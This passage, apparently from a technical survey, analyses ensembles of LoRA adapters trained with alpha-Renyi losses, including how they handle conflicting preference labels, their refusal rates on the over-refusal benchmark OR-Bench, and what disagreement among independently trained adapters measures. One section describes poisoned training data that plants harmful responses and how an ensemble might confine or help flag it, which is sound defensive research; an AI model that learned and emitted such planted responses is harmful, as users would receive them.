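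This is useful because it removes spread that doesn't improve prediction, but it also means that conflicting labels alone won't keep adapters apart. In the example of ten adapters split between 0.95 and 0.05, suppose the labels for the borderline request split evenly. We can measure each update by how much it moves an adapter's log odds of refusing. For an adapter at 0.95, a refusal label pushes the log odds up in proportion to 0.95^α × 0.05, where 0.05 is the adapter's remaining distance from certainty. A compliance label pushes them down in proportion to 0.05^α × 0.95. The downward push is therefore 19^(1−α) times the upward one.

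At α = 1 the pushes cancel and the adapter stays at 0.95. At α = 0.8 the downward push is 1.8 times as strong as the upward one, so the adapter drifts down towards 0.5, and by symmetry the adapters at 0.05 drift up towards it. If nothing else in the data opposes this, all ten end up predicting 0.5. With α below 1, the adapters stay apart only if no single adapter can represent the conflict, or if training stops before they converge.

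### When a small split pays

Whether members stay apart depends on how badly the model class fails. Let θ* be the best single parameter value, and suppose that the members spread slightly around it in one dimension, with variance s². This spread affects the expected loss in two ways.

The members' average loss rises by ½Vs², where V is the average curvature of the log loss at θ*. This curvature measures how quickly the overall fit worsens as a member moves away from θ*.

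Spread also earns a reward. To a first approximation, the α-Rényi loss on an example is lower than the average loss by ½α times the variance of the members' losses on that example. If g is the slope of the log loss at θ*, that variance is about g²s². Averaged over the data, the reward is ½αJs², where J is the average of g². The net change is

½ (V − αJ) s²

The slopes average to zero at θ*, because otherwise a single model could improve by moving. A large J therefore means that individual examples have steep slopes in opposite directions. Spread helps when the effect of these opposing slopes, scaled by α, is greater than the harm from moving away from θ*.

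With many parameters, V becomes the average matrix of second derivatives, and J averages the products of the slopes for each pair of parameters. The same comparison applies along every direction u in parameter space, so the lowest α at which a small spread starts to pay is

α_critical = min over u of (uᵀVu) / (uᵀJu)

If the model class contains the true distribution, V and J are equal and the critical value of α is 1. For the normal model with variance 1 and data with variance 4, V is 1 and J is 4, so the critical value is ¼. Above the critical value, the best normal distribution for the mean has variance 4 − 1/α, which is 3 at α = 1, as Lai and colleagues found, and 2.75 at α = 0.8. At α = 0.8, the pooled prediction has variance 3.75, slightly less than the data's variance of 4, so lowering α below 1 slightly worsens calibration.

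Cordero-Encinar and colleagues analyze a regression in which the data conflict at only some inputs. The input x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. When x is negative, the outcome follows a line with slope b, plus noise of variance σ². When x is positive, a share ε of the outcomes follow a steeper line, with slope b + a. The model is a line that can bend at zero, with constant noise. The best single fit has a slope of b + εa on the right, which matches the average outcome but understates the variation around it.

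Spread pays soonest in the parameter that changes only the right-hand slope. In that direction

uᵀVu = 1/(6σ²)

uᵀJu = 1/(6σ²) + ε(1 − ε)a²/(10σ⁴)

and dividing one by the other gives

α_critical = 5σ² / (5σ² + 3ε(1 − ε)a²)

With σ = 1, ε = 0.2 and a = 3, this is 5/9.32, or about 0.54. A small spread would therefore raise the loss at α = 0.5 and lower it at α = 0.8. With a spread in this direction, the members agree for every negative x and disagree more as x increases above zero. We would want adapters trained on data that conflict in places to behave this way.

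The calculation assumes that Q is a normal distribution, which limits what the members can represent. At α = 1, the best such Q gives the right-hand slope a variance of 1.44 around b + 0.6, a slope that neither group of outcomes follows. An unrestricted Q could match the data exactly by putting 80% of its weight on slope b and 20% on b + 3. So members can disagree where the data conflict even if no member describes either side of the conflict.

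The critical value also applies only to small splits. Suppose 99% of the observations come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and 1% from one with mean 10, both with variance 1, and the candidates are normal distributions with variance 1. Then V is 1, J is 1.99, and the critical α is about 0.50. At α = 0.3, spreading Q slightly around the best single mean doesn't lower the loss, but dividing Q between means of 0 and 10 in the right proportions lowers it by about 0.31 nats.

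Some conflicts are too mild for α = 0.8 to keep the adapters apart. In the earlier preference example, half of the labellers follow one reward and the other half toss a coin. If the three comparisons are equally common, the best single reward has a log loss of 0.588 nats and the correct mixture has 0.580. The critical α, above which the mixture has the lower loss, is about 0.92. At α = 0.8 the mixture's α-Rényi loss is 0.617, so the single reward has the lower loss even though it is slightly wrong. This happens because setting α below 1 penalizes spread, and here the penalty outweighs the gain in prediction.

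Lin and colleagues found a matching threshold numerically in the four-quadrant task, where two logistic regressions together describe the labels. Their loss is a weighted average of the pooled log loss and the members' average log loss, rather than one that raises probabilities to a power. Their version of the formula predicts that, with 1,000 examples, members will concentrate once their average log loss has more than about 25% of the weight. The members concentrated above that weight and stayed apart below it, and the change became sharper with more data.

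For adapters, Cordero-Encinar and colleagues suggest estimating the critical value within a small subspace of the parameters and adjusting α during training. They fixed α at 0.8 in their experiments, and they give no estimate of the critical value for the language models they trained.

### Members that merge

The results about Q allow it to be any distribution over parameters, and under the KL penalty the objective has at most one minimiser. Ten adapters, however, give a distribution on only ten points. The KL divergence from that distribution to a continuous prior is infinite, so the penalty needs a substitute.

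The penalty has one part that keeps parameters where the prior is high and another, an entropy term, that rewards Q for being spread out. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues describe a version that keeps both parts by replacing each adapter with a small cloud, which makes nearby adapters repel each other. But the width of the cloud is hard to choose when there are many parameters. Their experiments use a simpler version without the entropy term, where the remaining prior part acts like ordinary weight decay. They acknowledge that dropping the entropy term leaves "no explicit protection against particle collapse".

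The starting values matter because two adapters with identical parameters have the same responsibilities and gradients, so they stay identical unless randomness in training separates them. Standard LoRA members all begin with the same predictions as the base model, but the code in *Soft Specialists* starts both A and B at random values, so the members' predictions and responsibilities differ from the first step.

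This makes any remaining spread harder to interpret. The loss can preserve differences that help prediction, but the initial differences come from random numbers, so another run could divide the same conflict among the members differently.

### Long responses and starved members

Responsibilities depend on the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities, so small advantages per token accumulate. If one adapter is ahead of another by 0.05 nats per token, it is ahead by 10 nats over 200 tokens. At α = 0.8, the ratio of their responsibilities is then e⁸, or nearly 3,000 to 1. If one of ten adapters had this lead over each of the other nine, it would receive 99.7% of the training signal.

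An α that splits responsibility for short answers among the members can thus give one member nearly all the responsibility for a long answer, even though the members predict each token almost equally well. A smaller α would counter this, but the right value depends on the answer's length. The DPO version is much less sensitive to length because β shrinks the margin before it becomes a probability. With β = 0.1, members with margins Δ of 10 and 0 have preference probabilities of 0.73 and 0.50, and their responsibilities differ by a factor of only 1.36.

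Very uneven responsibilities can stop a member from learning. Lin and colleagues trained eight adapters on each of four language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 170,300 multiple-choice questions. On Qwen3-4B, training directly on the pooled loss (α = 1) reduced that loss less than the alternatives did. The pooled training loss was 0.261 nats, compared with 0.020 when they gave the members' average loss 10% of the weight and 0.004 when they trained the adapters independently.

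The cause was what they call responsibility starvation. If an adapter always answers "A" with near certainty, it gives almost no probability to the right answer when that answer is "B", so its responsibility is close to zero and it gets almost no correction. As long as other adapters answer "B", the pooled prediction is tolerable and the loss does little to change the bad adapter. On Llama 3.2-3B, three of the eight adapters gave the same answer letter to every question in one test set, and every adapter had a worse log loss than uniform guessing. Going from eight adapters to sixteen raised the pooled test loss from 0.610 to 0.960.

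On three of the test sets, the mutual information between the answer and the member's identity was 0.32 nats for the starved ensemble and below 0.001 with the 10% correction. Each question has one marked answer, so the labels contained no conflict for the members to represent, and nearly all of this disagreement came from the training.

With eight members and a 10% weight, the correction guarantees each member at least 1.25% of the signal from every example. The α-Rényi loss guarantees no such minimum, because a smaller α makes responsibilities shrink more slowly as pᵢ falls, but they still go to zero. When Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B with α = 0.8, the ensemble answered 85.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 85.6% for their own method and 78.3% for the α = 1 loss. An α of 0.8 therefore seems to avoid the most severe form of the problem.

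Independent training scored 86.0%. Each configuration was run only once, so differences of less than a point mean little, but there is no sign in these results that joint training improves accuracy on questions with one right answer. *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that eight jointly trained adapters scored 89.1% to 89.3%, about two percentage points higher than independently trained adapters merged into one. The gain may not come from joint training, because the baseline was merged and the joint ensemble used eight times as much training. Theory predicts a clear benefit only where single adapters fail in different ways, and these benchmarks may contain few such cases.

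### Shielding from contaminated examples

Uneven responsibilities could also be useful if some of the training data are corrupt. Let Lᵢ be member i's log loss on an example and L_min the lowest loss of any member. Then

wᵢ ≤ exp[−α (Lᵢ − L_min)]

Suppose someone has planted a harmful response in the data. A clean adapter has a loss of 12 nats on it, and another adapter, which has begun to learn the planted pattern, has a loss of 2. At α = 0.8, the clean adapter's gradient from this example is at most about 1/3,000 of its size in ordinary training. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues argue that the ensemble can confine the effect of poisoned examples to a few adapters in this way.

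As they point out, the protection depends on differences between the adapters' losses. If all the adapters assign the planted response equally low probability, their losses are similar and each gets about a tenth of the signal. This is likely early in training, when the adapters have had little time to diverge. It can also happen later with a kind of corruption that no adapter has yet learned.

Quarantine doesn't remove the poisoned behavior from the system either. In an ensemble of ten, the adapter that learned it keeps a tenth of the weight. If that adapter now produces the planted response almost every time, the pooled distribution gives the response a probability of about 0.1, and roughly one user in ten would receive it. An operator would have to find the adapter and remove it.

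To help find such examples, Cordero-Encinar and colleagues propose the effective sample size of the responsibilities:

ESS = 1 / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The ESS equals M when all members share an example equally and 1 when a single member takes all of it. For the ten adapters split between 0.95 and 0.05, a training label of "refuse" has an ESS of 5.9 at α = 0.8. An example on which one member leads the others by 10 nats has an ESS of about 1.01. They expect poisoned or conflicting examples to have a low ESS. If all members have a similarly high loss, the example is probably unlike anything the ensemble can model, and they suggest filtering it out or having the system abstain.

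They don't test the shielding or the diagnostic on poisoned language-model data. A low ESS would be hard to interpret by itself, because it can result from an attack, from honest labels by a small group of annotators, or from a long response on which one adapter is slightly better at every token. The calculation also needs a known response, so it can help a reviewer find suspicious training examples but can't show whether the members' disagreement about a new request comes from poison, a minority view or chance.

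## Do adapters trained on conflicting data disagree where the conflict lies?

Suppose 60% of labellers want a borderline request answered and 40% want it refused. A single adapter can match this split by assigning a probability of 0.6 to answering, so theory doesn't predict that adapters trained on these labels will disagree. When α is below 1, the α-Rényi loss is lower for ten copies of that adapter than for a divided ensemble, just as it was lower for coin C than for a mixture of A and B.

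Cordero-Encinar and colleagues nevertheless describe the spread as "manifesting contradictory or conflicting data as epistemic uncertainty". In their regression example, the members spread out where the data conflict, but only because the model assumes a constant noise level, which is wrong there. A yes-or-no label has no separate noise level, so an adapter that assigns the right probability to answering also has the right variance, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

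Much the same is true of whole responses. A language model samples each token based on the tokens before it, so a single adapter can begin an answer 60% of the time and a refusal 40% of the time, then continue consistently with whichever it began.

### When one adapter is not enough

An adapter's rank might be too low to match the labels. Suppose labellers want 90% of requests about locks answered but only 30% of requests about alarms, and a very small adapter can only give both topics the same probability of an answer. With equal numbers of each, its best fit is 0.6 for both. A mixture of such adapters also gives both topics the same probability, so it does no better. A mixture of low-rank adapters helps only if their errors can offset each other, as those of the two logistic regressions did in the four-quadrant task because the regressions drew different boundaries.

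Low rank doesn't seem to have been a serious obstacle in the published experiments. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues tried ranks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on multiple-choice questions, and rank 4 worked best for two of their three models and rank 8 for the third. This result isn't conclusive, because a larger adapter can fit the training data more closely and still do worse on other questions.

Strong regularisation can also keep an adapter from reaching the right split. If the base model refuses 95% of these requests and a heavy penalty keeps every adapter's refusal rate above 80%, all the adapters err in the same direction and averaging can't correct them. The penalty also reduces spread directly. In the analysis of small splits, the curvature of the prior adds to V, the harm from moving away from the best single adapter, so a stronger prior raises the α at which a split starts to help.

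The preference model used in DPO is a more likely source of misspecification. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single Bradley–Terry model can't represent a mixture of Bradley–Terry labellers. This is why the best single reward couldn't match the mixture in the earlier preference example. The failure appears only when labellers compare at least three responses to the same request, because a single reward can match any split when there is one pair per request. Even with three responses, the conflict in that example was too mild to keep adapters apart at α = 0.8.

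### Labellers who are consistent across requests

Conflict can also have a structure that no single label reveals. Suppose 60% of labellers always want borderline requests answered, 40% always want them refused, and each person labels one request about locks and one about alarms. A single adapter at 0.6 treats the two labels as unrelated, while an ensemble with one adapter for each camp can represent the link:

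| One person's two labels | Single adapter at 0.6 | Two camps |
|---|---|---|
| Answer both | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Answer one, refuse the other | 0.48 | 0 |
| Refuse both | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The two camps are right, but the usual training losses don't reward them for it. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the α-Rényi method each sum one term per example, and each term depends only on the probabilities for that example, so shuffling the labels among the labellers would leave the total unchanged. At α = 1, the single adapter and the two camps have the same loss, 0.673 nats per label. At α = 0.8, the camps do worse, with a loss of 0.841.

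To reward the camps, the loss would have to score all of one labeller's choices together:

−(1/α) log ∫ ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | xⱼ, θ)^α dQ(θ)

where j runs over that labeller's examples. With two labels each and α = 0.8, the camps would then have a loss of 0.84 nats per labeller, compared with 1.35 for the single adapter. Each further label would widen the gap. This calculation needs a record of who gave which label, and preference data often lack one.

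The strength of such links in practice has to be measured. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats labelling habits as lasting traits and describes, for example, one annotator who tends to choose "Neutral" where the context suggests a stronger label. People also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, although with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

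*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a way to measure how an annotator's labels are linked across prompts. It divides the variance of one annotator's ratings within a theme, such as a particular type of harm, by the variance expected in random sets of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio well below 1 suggests a stable view on that theme, and a ratio near 1 suggests none. The measure would miss some camps, because a person who is equally strict about every theme would have a ratio near 1 even though strictness links all of their labels.

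### What anonymous labels can reveal

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the model. One example is the labeller's identity. Another is the labelling instruction, when a developer merges data labelled for helpfulness with data labelled for harmlessness.

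They prove that a standard reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, the share of comparisons a response wins against randomly chosen alternatives. This can favour a compromise over responses with a higher average reward. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third mildly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so DPO ranks them first. *The Sign Estimator* likewise finds that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

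To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a single model to output a distribution of scores for each response instead of one score. They note that the width of this distribution need not shrink to zero, even with unlimited data. In a simulation where a hidden variable affected only some of the alternatives, the model gave those alternatives wide distributions.

They also compared training sets with and without a known conflict. With only helpfulness labels, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores, and with only harmlessness labels they explained 77%. With both sets combined, the figure fell to 53%. A second version of the model showed the same pattern, with lower figures throughout.

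The spread also seems to have been larger where the two labelling objectives conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the second version on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. When they ranked responses by average score, the harmful response ranked above a safe one in 32.1% of pairs. When they ranked by a very low percentile of each distribution, which penalises spread, this fell to 13.4%, and accuracy in judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. So a single model can learn where two labelling objectives conflict, if its output can represent the disagreement.

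You can't tell from a wide distribution what kind of disagreement produced it, because hidden context, as they define it, includes one person's random inconsistency. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous two-way choices on a question can't identify the kind of disagreement either. An even split could come from labellers who all choose at random, from two firm camps, or from people who see a tie but have to pick a side. If the right response to the disagreement differs between these cases, no test based only on such labels can reliably choose it.

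Asking the same people again helps. Code the two choices as +1 and −1, and let τ be the variance across labellers of each person's average choice. Then

P(two different people disagree) − P(one person disagrees with themselves) = τ/2

When labels split evenly, τ is 1 if people hold firm opposing preferences and 0 if they choose at random. If different people disagreed half the time and individuals reversed themselves 32% of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, τ would be 0.36. Ties also give τ = 0 when people are forced to choose, so detecting them requires letting people decline. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, only repeated labels combined with an option to abstain reliably separated all three cases.

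Shirali and colleagues similarly find that standard estimators can't recover how much rewards vary between anonymous labellers, but that data linking two labels by the same person make it possible. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for moving from binary to ternary preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes several methods that try to infer hidden types and train a policy for each, but Shirali and colleagues caution that identifying the types requires extra assumptions. An ensemble of adapters trained on anonymous pairs has the same limit, because its members may come to resemble camps of labellers, but we can't confirm from the labels that the camps exist.

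### Eight adapters on multiple-choice questions

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues ran two experiments with their training method, using Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2-1.5B and Nemotron-3-8B. In the first, they trained eight adapters per model for five epochs on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The adapters performed similarly at α = 0, but at α = 0.8 different adapters did relatively well on different questions, mainly those the base model had answered wrongly.

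They measured this by each adapter's share of the total probability that the ensemble gave to the correct answer. Such shares can exaggerate differences on hard questions. If one adapter gives the correct answer a probability of 0.04 and the other seven give it 0.01, the first has a share of 36% and the others 9% each, although all eight rate the answer as very unlikely. This could explain part of the pattern on questions the base model missed.

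MMLU also has one marked answer per question, so the adapters have no conflict between labellers to represent. The result shows that the loss can make adapters specialise, but not that they specialise according to disagreements in the data.

### Ten adapters and borderline requests

The second experiment, which produced the Nemotron refusal rates given at the start, is closer to the question. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues trained ten rank-4 adapters per model on UltraFeedback, a general set of preference pairs, and tested them on prompts from OR-Bench. They generated 12 responses per adapter for each prompt and used another language model to identify the refusals.

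*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for finding models that refuse too much. A language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote them as harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The main set has 80,000 approved prompts. The hard split has about 1,000 approved prompts that several leading models refused, and the toxic split has 600 prompts that a model should refuse.

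The table gives the mean refusal rate and the variance across adapters. The percentage after each variance is its share of m(1 − m), the largest variance possible for a mean of m. The variance reaches that maximum only if every adapter either always or never refuses a given prompt.

| Model and split | Mean, α = 0 | Variance, α = 0 | Mean, α = 0.8 | Variance, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, main | 0.029 | 0.006 (21%) | 0.024 | 0.005 (21%) |
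| Phi-3, hard | 0.232 | 0.054 (30%) | 0.297 | 0.118 (57%) |
| Phi-3, toxic | 0.662 | 0.050 (22%) | 0.653 | 0.052 (23%) |
| Qwen2, main | 0.004 | 0.0003 (8%) | 0.003 | 0.0001 (3%) |
| Qwen2, hard | 0.142 | 0.045 (37%) | 0.189 | 0.096 (63%) |
| Qwen2, toxic | 0.281 | 0.020 (10%) | 0.256 | 0.022 (12%) |
| Nemotron, main | 0.005 | 0.00001 (0.2%) | 0.003 | 0.00001 (0.3%) |
| Nemotron, hard | 0.446 | 0.060 (24%) | 0.485 | 0.141 (56%) |
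| Nemotron, toxic | 0.678 | 0.047 (22%) | 0.719 | 0.046 (23%) |

On the hard split, the variance more than doubled in all three models when α went from 0 to 0.8. The higher mean refusal rates explain little of this. For Phi-3, the largest possible variance rose by 17%, from 0.178 to 0.209, while the actual variance rose by 119%. On the toxic split the variance barely changed, so α = 0.8 did not make the adapters disagree more about everything.

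The figures make most sense as variances computed for each prompt and then averaged, because ten adapters whose overall refusal rates averaged 0.004 could not have a variance of 0.0003. If so, the percentages may understate how divided the adapters were, since a prompt that every adapter refuses raises the mean but adds nothing to the variance.

Sampling noise also adds to the measured disagreement. An estimate of a refusal probability q from 12 responses has a variance of q(1 − q)/12, or 0.021 when q is one half, so even ten identical adapters would appear to disagree a little. For Phi-3 on the hard split, noise accounts for at most about 0.011 of the variance at α = 0 and 0.008 at α = 0.8, so the increase remains after allowing for noise. On the toxic split, noise could account for most of Qwen2's variance of 0.020. Nemotron's variance of 0.00001 on the main set is puzzlingly low. Refusals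 scattered at random at a rate of 0.005 would produce a variance of about 0.0004, so nearly all of the refusals must have come from a few prompts that every adapter refused every time.

The table has no repeated training runs, so it can't show how much these variances would change between runs. But the same increase appears in three different models, which is reasonable evidence that α = 0.8 makes adapters disagree more about the hard prompts in this setting.

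### Was there a conflict in the training data?

It is much less clear that the adapters disagree *because* their training data conflicted. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the preferred response scored more than one point higher than the rejected one, which removed the close calls where judges are most likely to contradict one another or themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* similarly tested its models only on strong preferences because the slight ones were too inconsistent. Filtering this way is sensible for getting clean data, but it makes the effect of conflict harder to test.

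The filter would keep strong preferences that point in opposite directions, but UltraFeedback was unlikely to contain such conflicts between people because its scores come from GPT-4. The version they used also has only one pair of responses per prompt, so the Bradley–Terry failure that requires three responses could not arise within a prompt. They chose a data set separate from OR-Bench to avoid training on the test, which is good practice, but it means the refusal rates show how the adapters extrapolate from general preferences to borderline requests.

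Adapters would probably disagree on the hard split whatever their training data contained. Cui and colleagues selected its prompts because leading models refused them although the moderators had judged them safe, so many lie near the boundary between answering and refusing, where small differences between adapters change refusal rates most. If two adapters' log odds of refusing are 1 above and 1 below those for a refusal rate of 0.5, their refusal rates are 0.73 and 0.27, with a variance of 0.053. Around a rate of 0.97, the same differences in log odds give rates of 0.99 and 0.92, with a variance of 0.001.

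DPO magnifies small differences further. With β = 0.1, an adapter's odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by the adapter's preference odds raised to the tenth power. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to refuse or answer. An adapter that correctly learns that 60% of labellers prefer the answer would then answer 98% of the time. Two adapters that estimate that 55% and 45% of labellers prefer refusing would refuse 88% and 12% of the time, respectively. An ensemble split evenly between them would have a variance of 0.146, slightly more than Nemotron's 0.141. Adapters can therefore behave in nearly opposite ways while predicting almost the same labeller preferences.

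OR-Bench implies a right answer, which is to comply with the main and hard prompts and refuse the toxic ones. By that standard, the mean refusal rate on the hard split got worse in all three models at α = 0.8. But the benchmark's labels are not always reliable. In a check against expert labels, the three moderators passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of prompts were toxic before moderation, which they treat as an upper limit, about 1.8% of the approved prompts would be toxic. That is up to 1,400 of the 80,000, more than the entire hard split, and selecting hard prompts by whether leading models refuse them would tend to include these toxic ones. Unless later checks removed them, some of the adapters that refuse hard prompts may be right.

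The benchmark doesn't record how people divide over each prompt, so nobody can check whether the adapters disagree on the same prompts as people do, or simply on prompts that are hard for language models to classify as safe or harmful.

### An experiment that varies the conflict

A direct test would vary only the amount of conflict in the training data. No published study of adapter ensembles appears to have done this. Two studies vary the training procedure instead. The five adapters in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) differ in rank, learning rate, the layers they modify, random seed and the resampled data they learn from. Those in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) differ only in random seed.

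Shirali and colleagues came closer to testing this. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3-8B on preference pairs relabelled by three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Training with DPO on anonymous labels produced a model that agreed with the average reward on how to rank responses in 67.4% of test cases, and a loss that used only unanimous labels raised this to 71.7%. They wanted the best single policy, so they did not measure whether separately adapted models disagreed more where the simulated users disagreed.

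The same relabelling could supply the missing experiment. A researcher would choose several topics of borderline request and give each a different pattern of labels. If the adapters are flexible enough and train to convergence at α = 0.8, theory predicts:

| Labels for the topic | Expected spread |
|---|---|
| Many labels, all in agreement | None |
| Many labels, each chosen at random 60/40 | None |
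| Many labels from two consistent camps, 60/40, with identities hidden | None, exactly as for random labels |
| Few labels, all in agreement | Some, shrinking as labels are added |

Rotating each topic through the four patterns across runs would help separate the effect of its labels from the topic's own difficulty. Training with several random seeds would show how much of the spread comes from the starting values. The researcher should also calculate preference probabilities directly from the model, which avoids the noise of 12 sampled responses and DPO's magnification of small differences. Measuring spread in log odds would make topics with different average probabilities easier to compare.

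If the random and camp topics showed more spread than the topic with many agreeing labels, adapters would be disagreeing where the conflict lies, contrary to the simple theory. Repeating the runs with different settings would help explain why. If the spread shrank at higher rank, that would suggest limited capacity, and if it shrank with longer training, that would suggest the adapters had not yet converged. A final set of runs could score each labeller's choices together. If the method can find real camps, its adapters should then separate on the camp topic but not on the random one.

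## What does disagreement among independently trained adapters measure?

For most adapter ensembles, a developer independently trains the same adapter several times on the same data with different random seeds, then treats the disagreement among the results as epistemic uncertainty.

The seed sets the starting values of the adapter's random matrix A and the order of the training examples. Disagreement among the members therefore shows how much the final predictions depend on these two random choices. It can reveal where the data don't settle the prediction, since random choices can affect the result most there. But the amount of disagreement also depends on the training settings, and it can't reveal an error that all the members share.

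### Five runs of the same fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues brought this practice to large language models in 2023. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, pooling five adapters usually gave considerably better accuracy and calibration than using one. Pooling up to twenty helped further, with diminishing returns.

They also tested the two sources of randomness separately. Either was enough for a useful ensemble, but shuffling the data contributed more than varying the starting values. Studies of networks trained from scratch often find the opposite, probably because those networks don't all start as the same function. A strong regularisation penalty for departing from the base model's predictions, or very early stopping, could eliminate the ensemble's benefit, because members that stay close to the base model also stay close to one another. A developer can thus lower the measured uncertainty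 by changing a training setting, without learning anything new about the questions.

In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) trained ensembles of five rank-8 adapters on Mistral-7B. Each ensemble trained on either CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, or one of two parts of MMLU, science and engineering (STEM) or social sciences. They then tested whether disagreement, measured by mutual information, was higher on subjects the ensemble had not trained on. Their score was the probability that a random question from another subject has higher mutual information than a random question from the training subject, so 0.5 is chance.

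The ensemble trained on CommonsenseQA scored above 0.5, though not close to 1. The one trained on STEM scored below 0.5, so its members disagreed more about the subject they were trained on than about the others. Balabanov and Linander suggest that STEM questions are harder for this model. If so, mutual information reflected difficulty more than whether the training data had covered the subject.

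Low disagreement did not guarantee a right answer either. When Balabanov and Linander tested the CommonsenseQA ensemble on STEM, many of its wrong answers had high entropy but low mutual information, so all five members were unsure in much the same way. Under the standard decomposition, this uncertainty counts as aleatoric, although each question has one right answer. They accept the label because they think aleatoric uncertainty depends on the model's architecture. Their example is the square root of 123456789, which has a definite value that a language model may be unable to produce.

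Disagreement also depended on when training stopped. The adapters began to overfit after a couple of epochs (passes through the data). On CommonsenseQA, they then became confident in different answers, so the pooled prediction had a much lower log loss than a typical member's. When the same ensemble answered STEM questions, overfitting raised mutual information more for wrong answers than for right ones, as a warning signal should. But pooling did not significantly help adapters trained on either part of MMLU, which Balabanov and Linander attribute to the small training sets. In the workshop version of the paper, Balabanov and Linander (2025) add that the overfitted models retained more acquired knowledge than expected.

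They present the ensemble as an approximate Bayesian posterior with one narrow peak around each member, and they centre the prior on the base model's weights. The objective then separates into an ordinary fine-tuning loss for each member plus a penalty on the size of BA. No set of five adapters would achieve a lower value of this objective than five copies of the best one. So the derivation justifies the training loss, but it gives no reason to expect the spread among members to match the width of the posterior.

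### A distribution around one adapter

Bayesian alternatives train a single adapter and fit a distribution around it. A Laplace approximation trains the adapter as usual, then uses the curvature of the loss at the trained weights to set the width of a normal distribution. Variational methods such as BLoB learn the width during training. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) puts the distribution on small matrices that control A and B, and uses a learned transformation so that the distribution need not be normal. Its training takes about 1.23 times as long as an ordinary adapter's, and drawing two samples for each prediction takes about 1.5 times as long as a single pass.

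They compared these methods on Llama-2-7B. The table shows their results on the small version of WinoGrande, a set of commonsense questions. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 68.0% | 30.8 | 2.75 |
| Temperature scaling | 67.0% | 12.8 | 0.68 |
| Laplace | 66.9% | 7.8 | 0.66 |
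| BLoB | 69.1% | 9.4 | 0.63 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 70.9% | 4.9 | 0.79 |

Temperature scaling flattens every prediction by the same fixed factor and adds no spread, yet its log loss is close to the best in the table. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a distribution over adapters has captured what the model doesn't know. The Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage on a set of mathematics problems with a 14-billion-parameter model, where temperature scaling reduced the log loss only from 2.17 to 1.96, compared with 0.81 for Laplace and 0.51 for Bayesian-LoRA.

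### When training pins the predictions down

Young proves two theorems about what independently trained members disagree on. The first covers training that leaves no choice about the prediction.

The locksmiths' association in the earlier example follows its own rule 90% of the time. If a developer has training data from many such associations, half strict and half permissive, the best available prediction for a new one is a refusal probability of 0.5. Every run that trains well enough will learn this prediction, so the members will agree exactly and their mutual information will be zero. But finding out the new association's rule would reduce the uncertainty by 0.368 nats.

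The general theorem makes three assumptions:

- The model class contains the best possible prediction given the data, and no other prediction has an equally low expected log loss.
- Runs with different seeds all approach this prediction as training continues.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and equals zero when the members agree. Both variance and mutual information qualify.

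The expected disagreement then goes to zero for an ensemble of any size, while the true epistemic uncertainty does not change. In an ensemble drawn faithfully from the posterior, about half the members would predict 0.9 and half would predict 0.1, giving the correct value of 0.368. Ordinary training instead makes every member average over the two rules.

Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks on a problem where the true value was 0.368 nats. Mutual information among the members was 0.231 nats early in training and 0.00035 by the end.

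Most of this argument also applies to adapters. The uniqueness assumption concerns predictions, so it doesn't matter that many pairs of adapter matrices B and A give the same model. The proof also doesn't really need the class to contain the truth, because disagreement vanishes whenever all runs approach the same prediction, even if that prediction is wrong. For example, if coin models A and B were the only choices, every run with enough tosses would settle on model A, as BMA does.

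Actual fine-tuning often stops well short of this limit. It may repeat a few hundred or a few thousand examples several times, and separate runs can end in different local optima. Balabanov and Linander's adapters moved apart as they overfitted, whereas under the theorem's conditions they would have converged. The theorem applies when relevant data is plentiful and training succeeds, and it gives one reason why agreement among members can be uninformative.

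### What the random start leaves behind

Young's second theorem covers the opposite case, in which many different solutions fit the training data perfectly.

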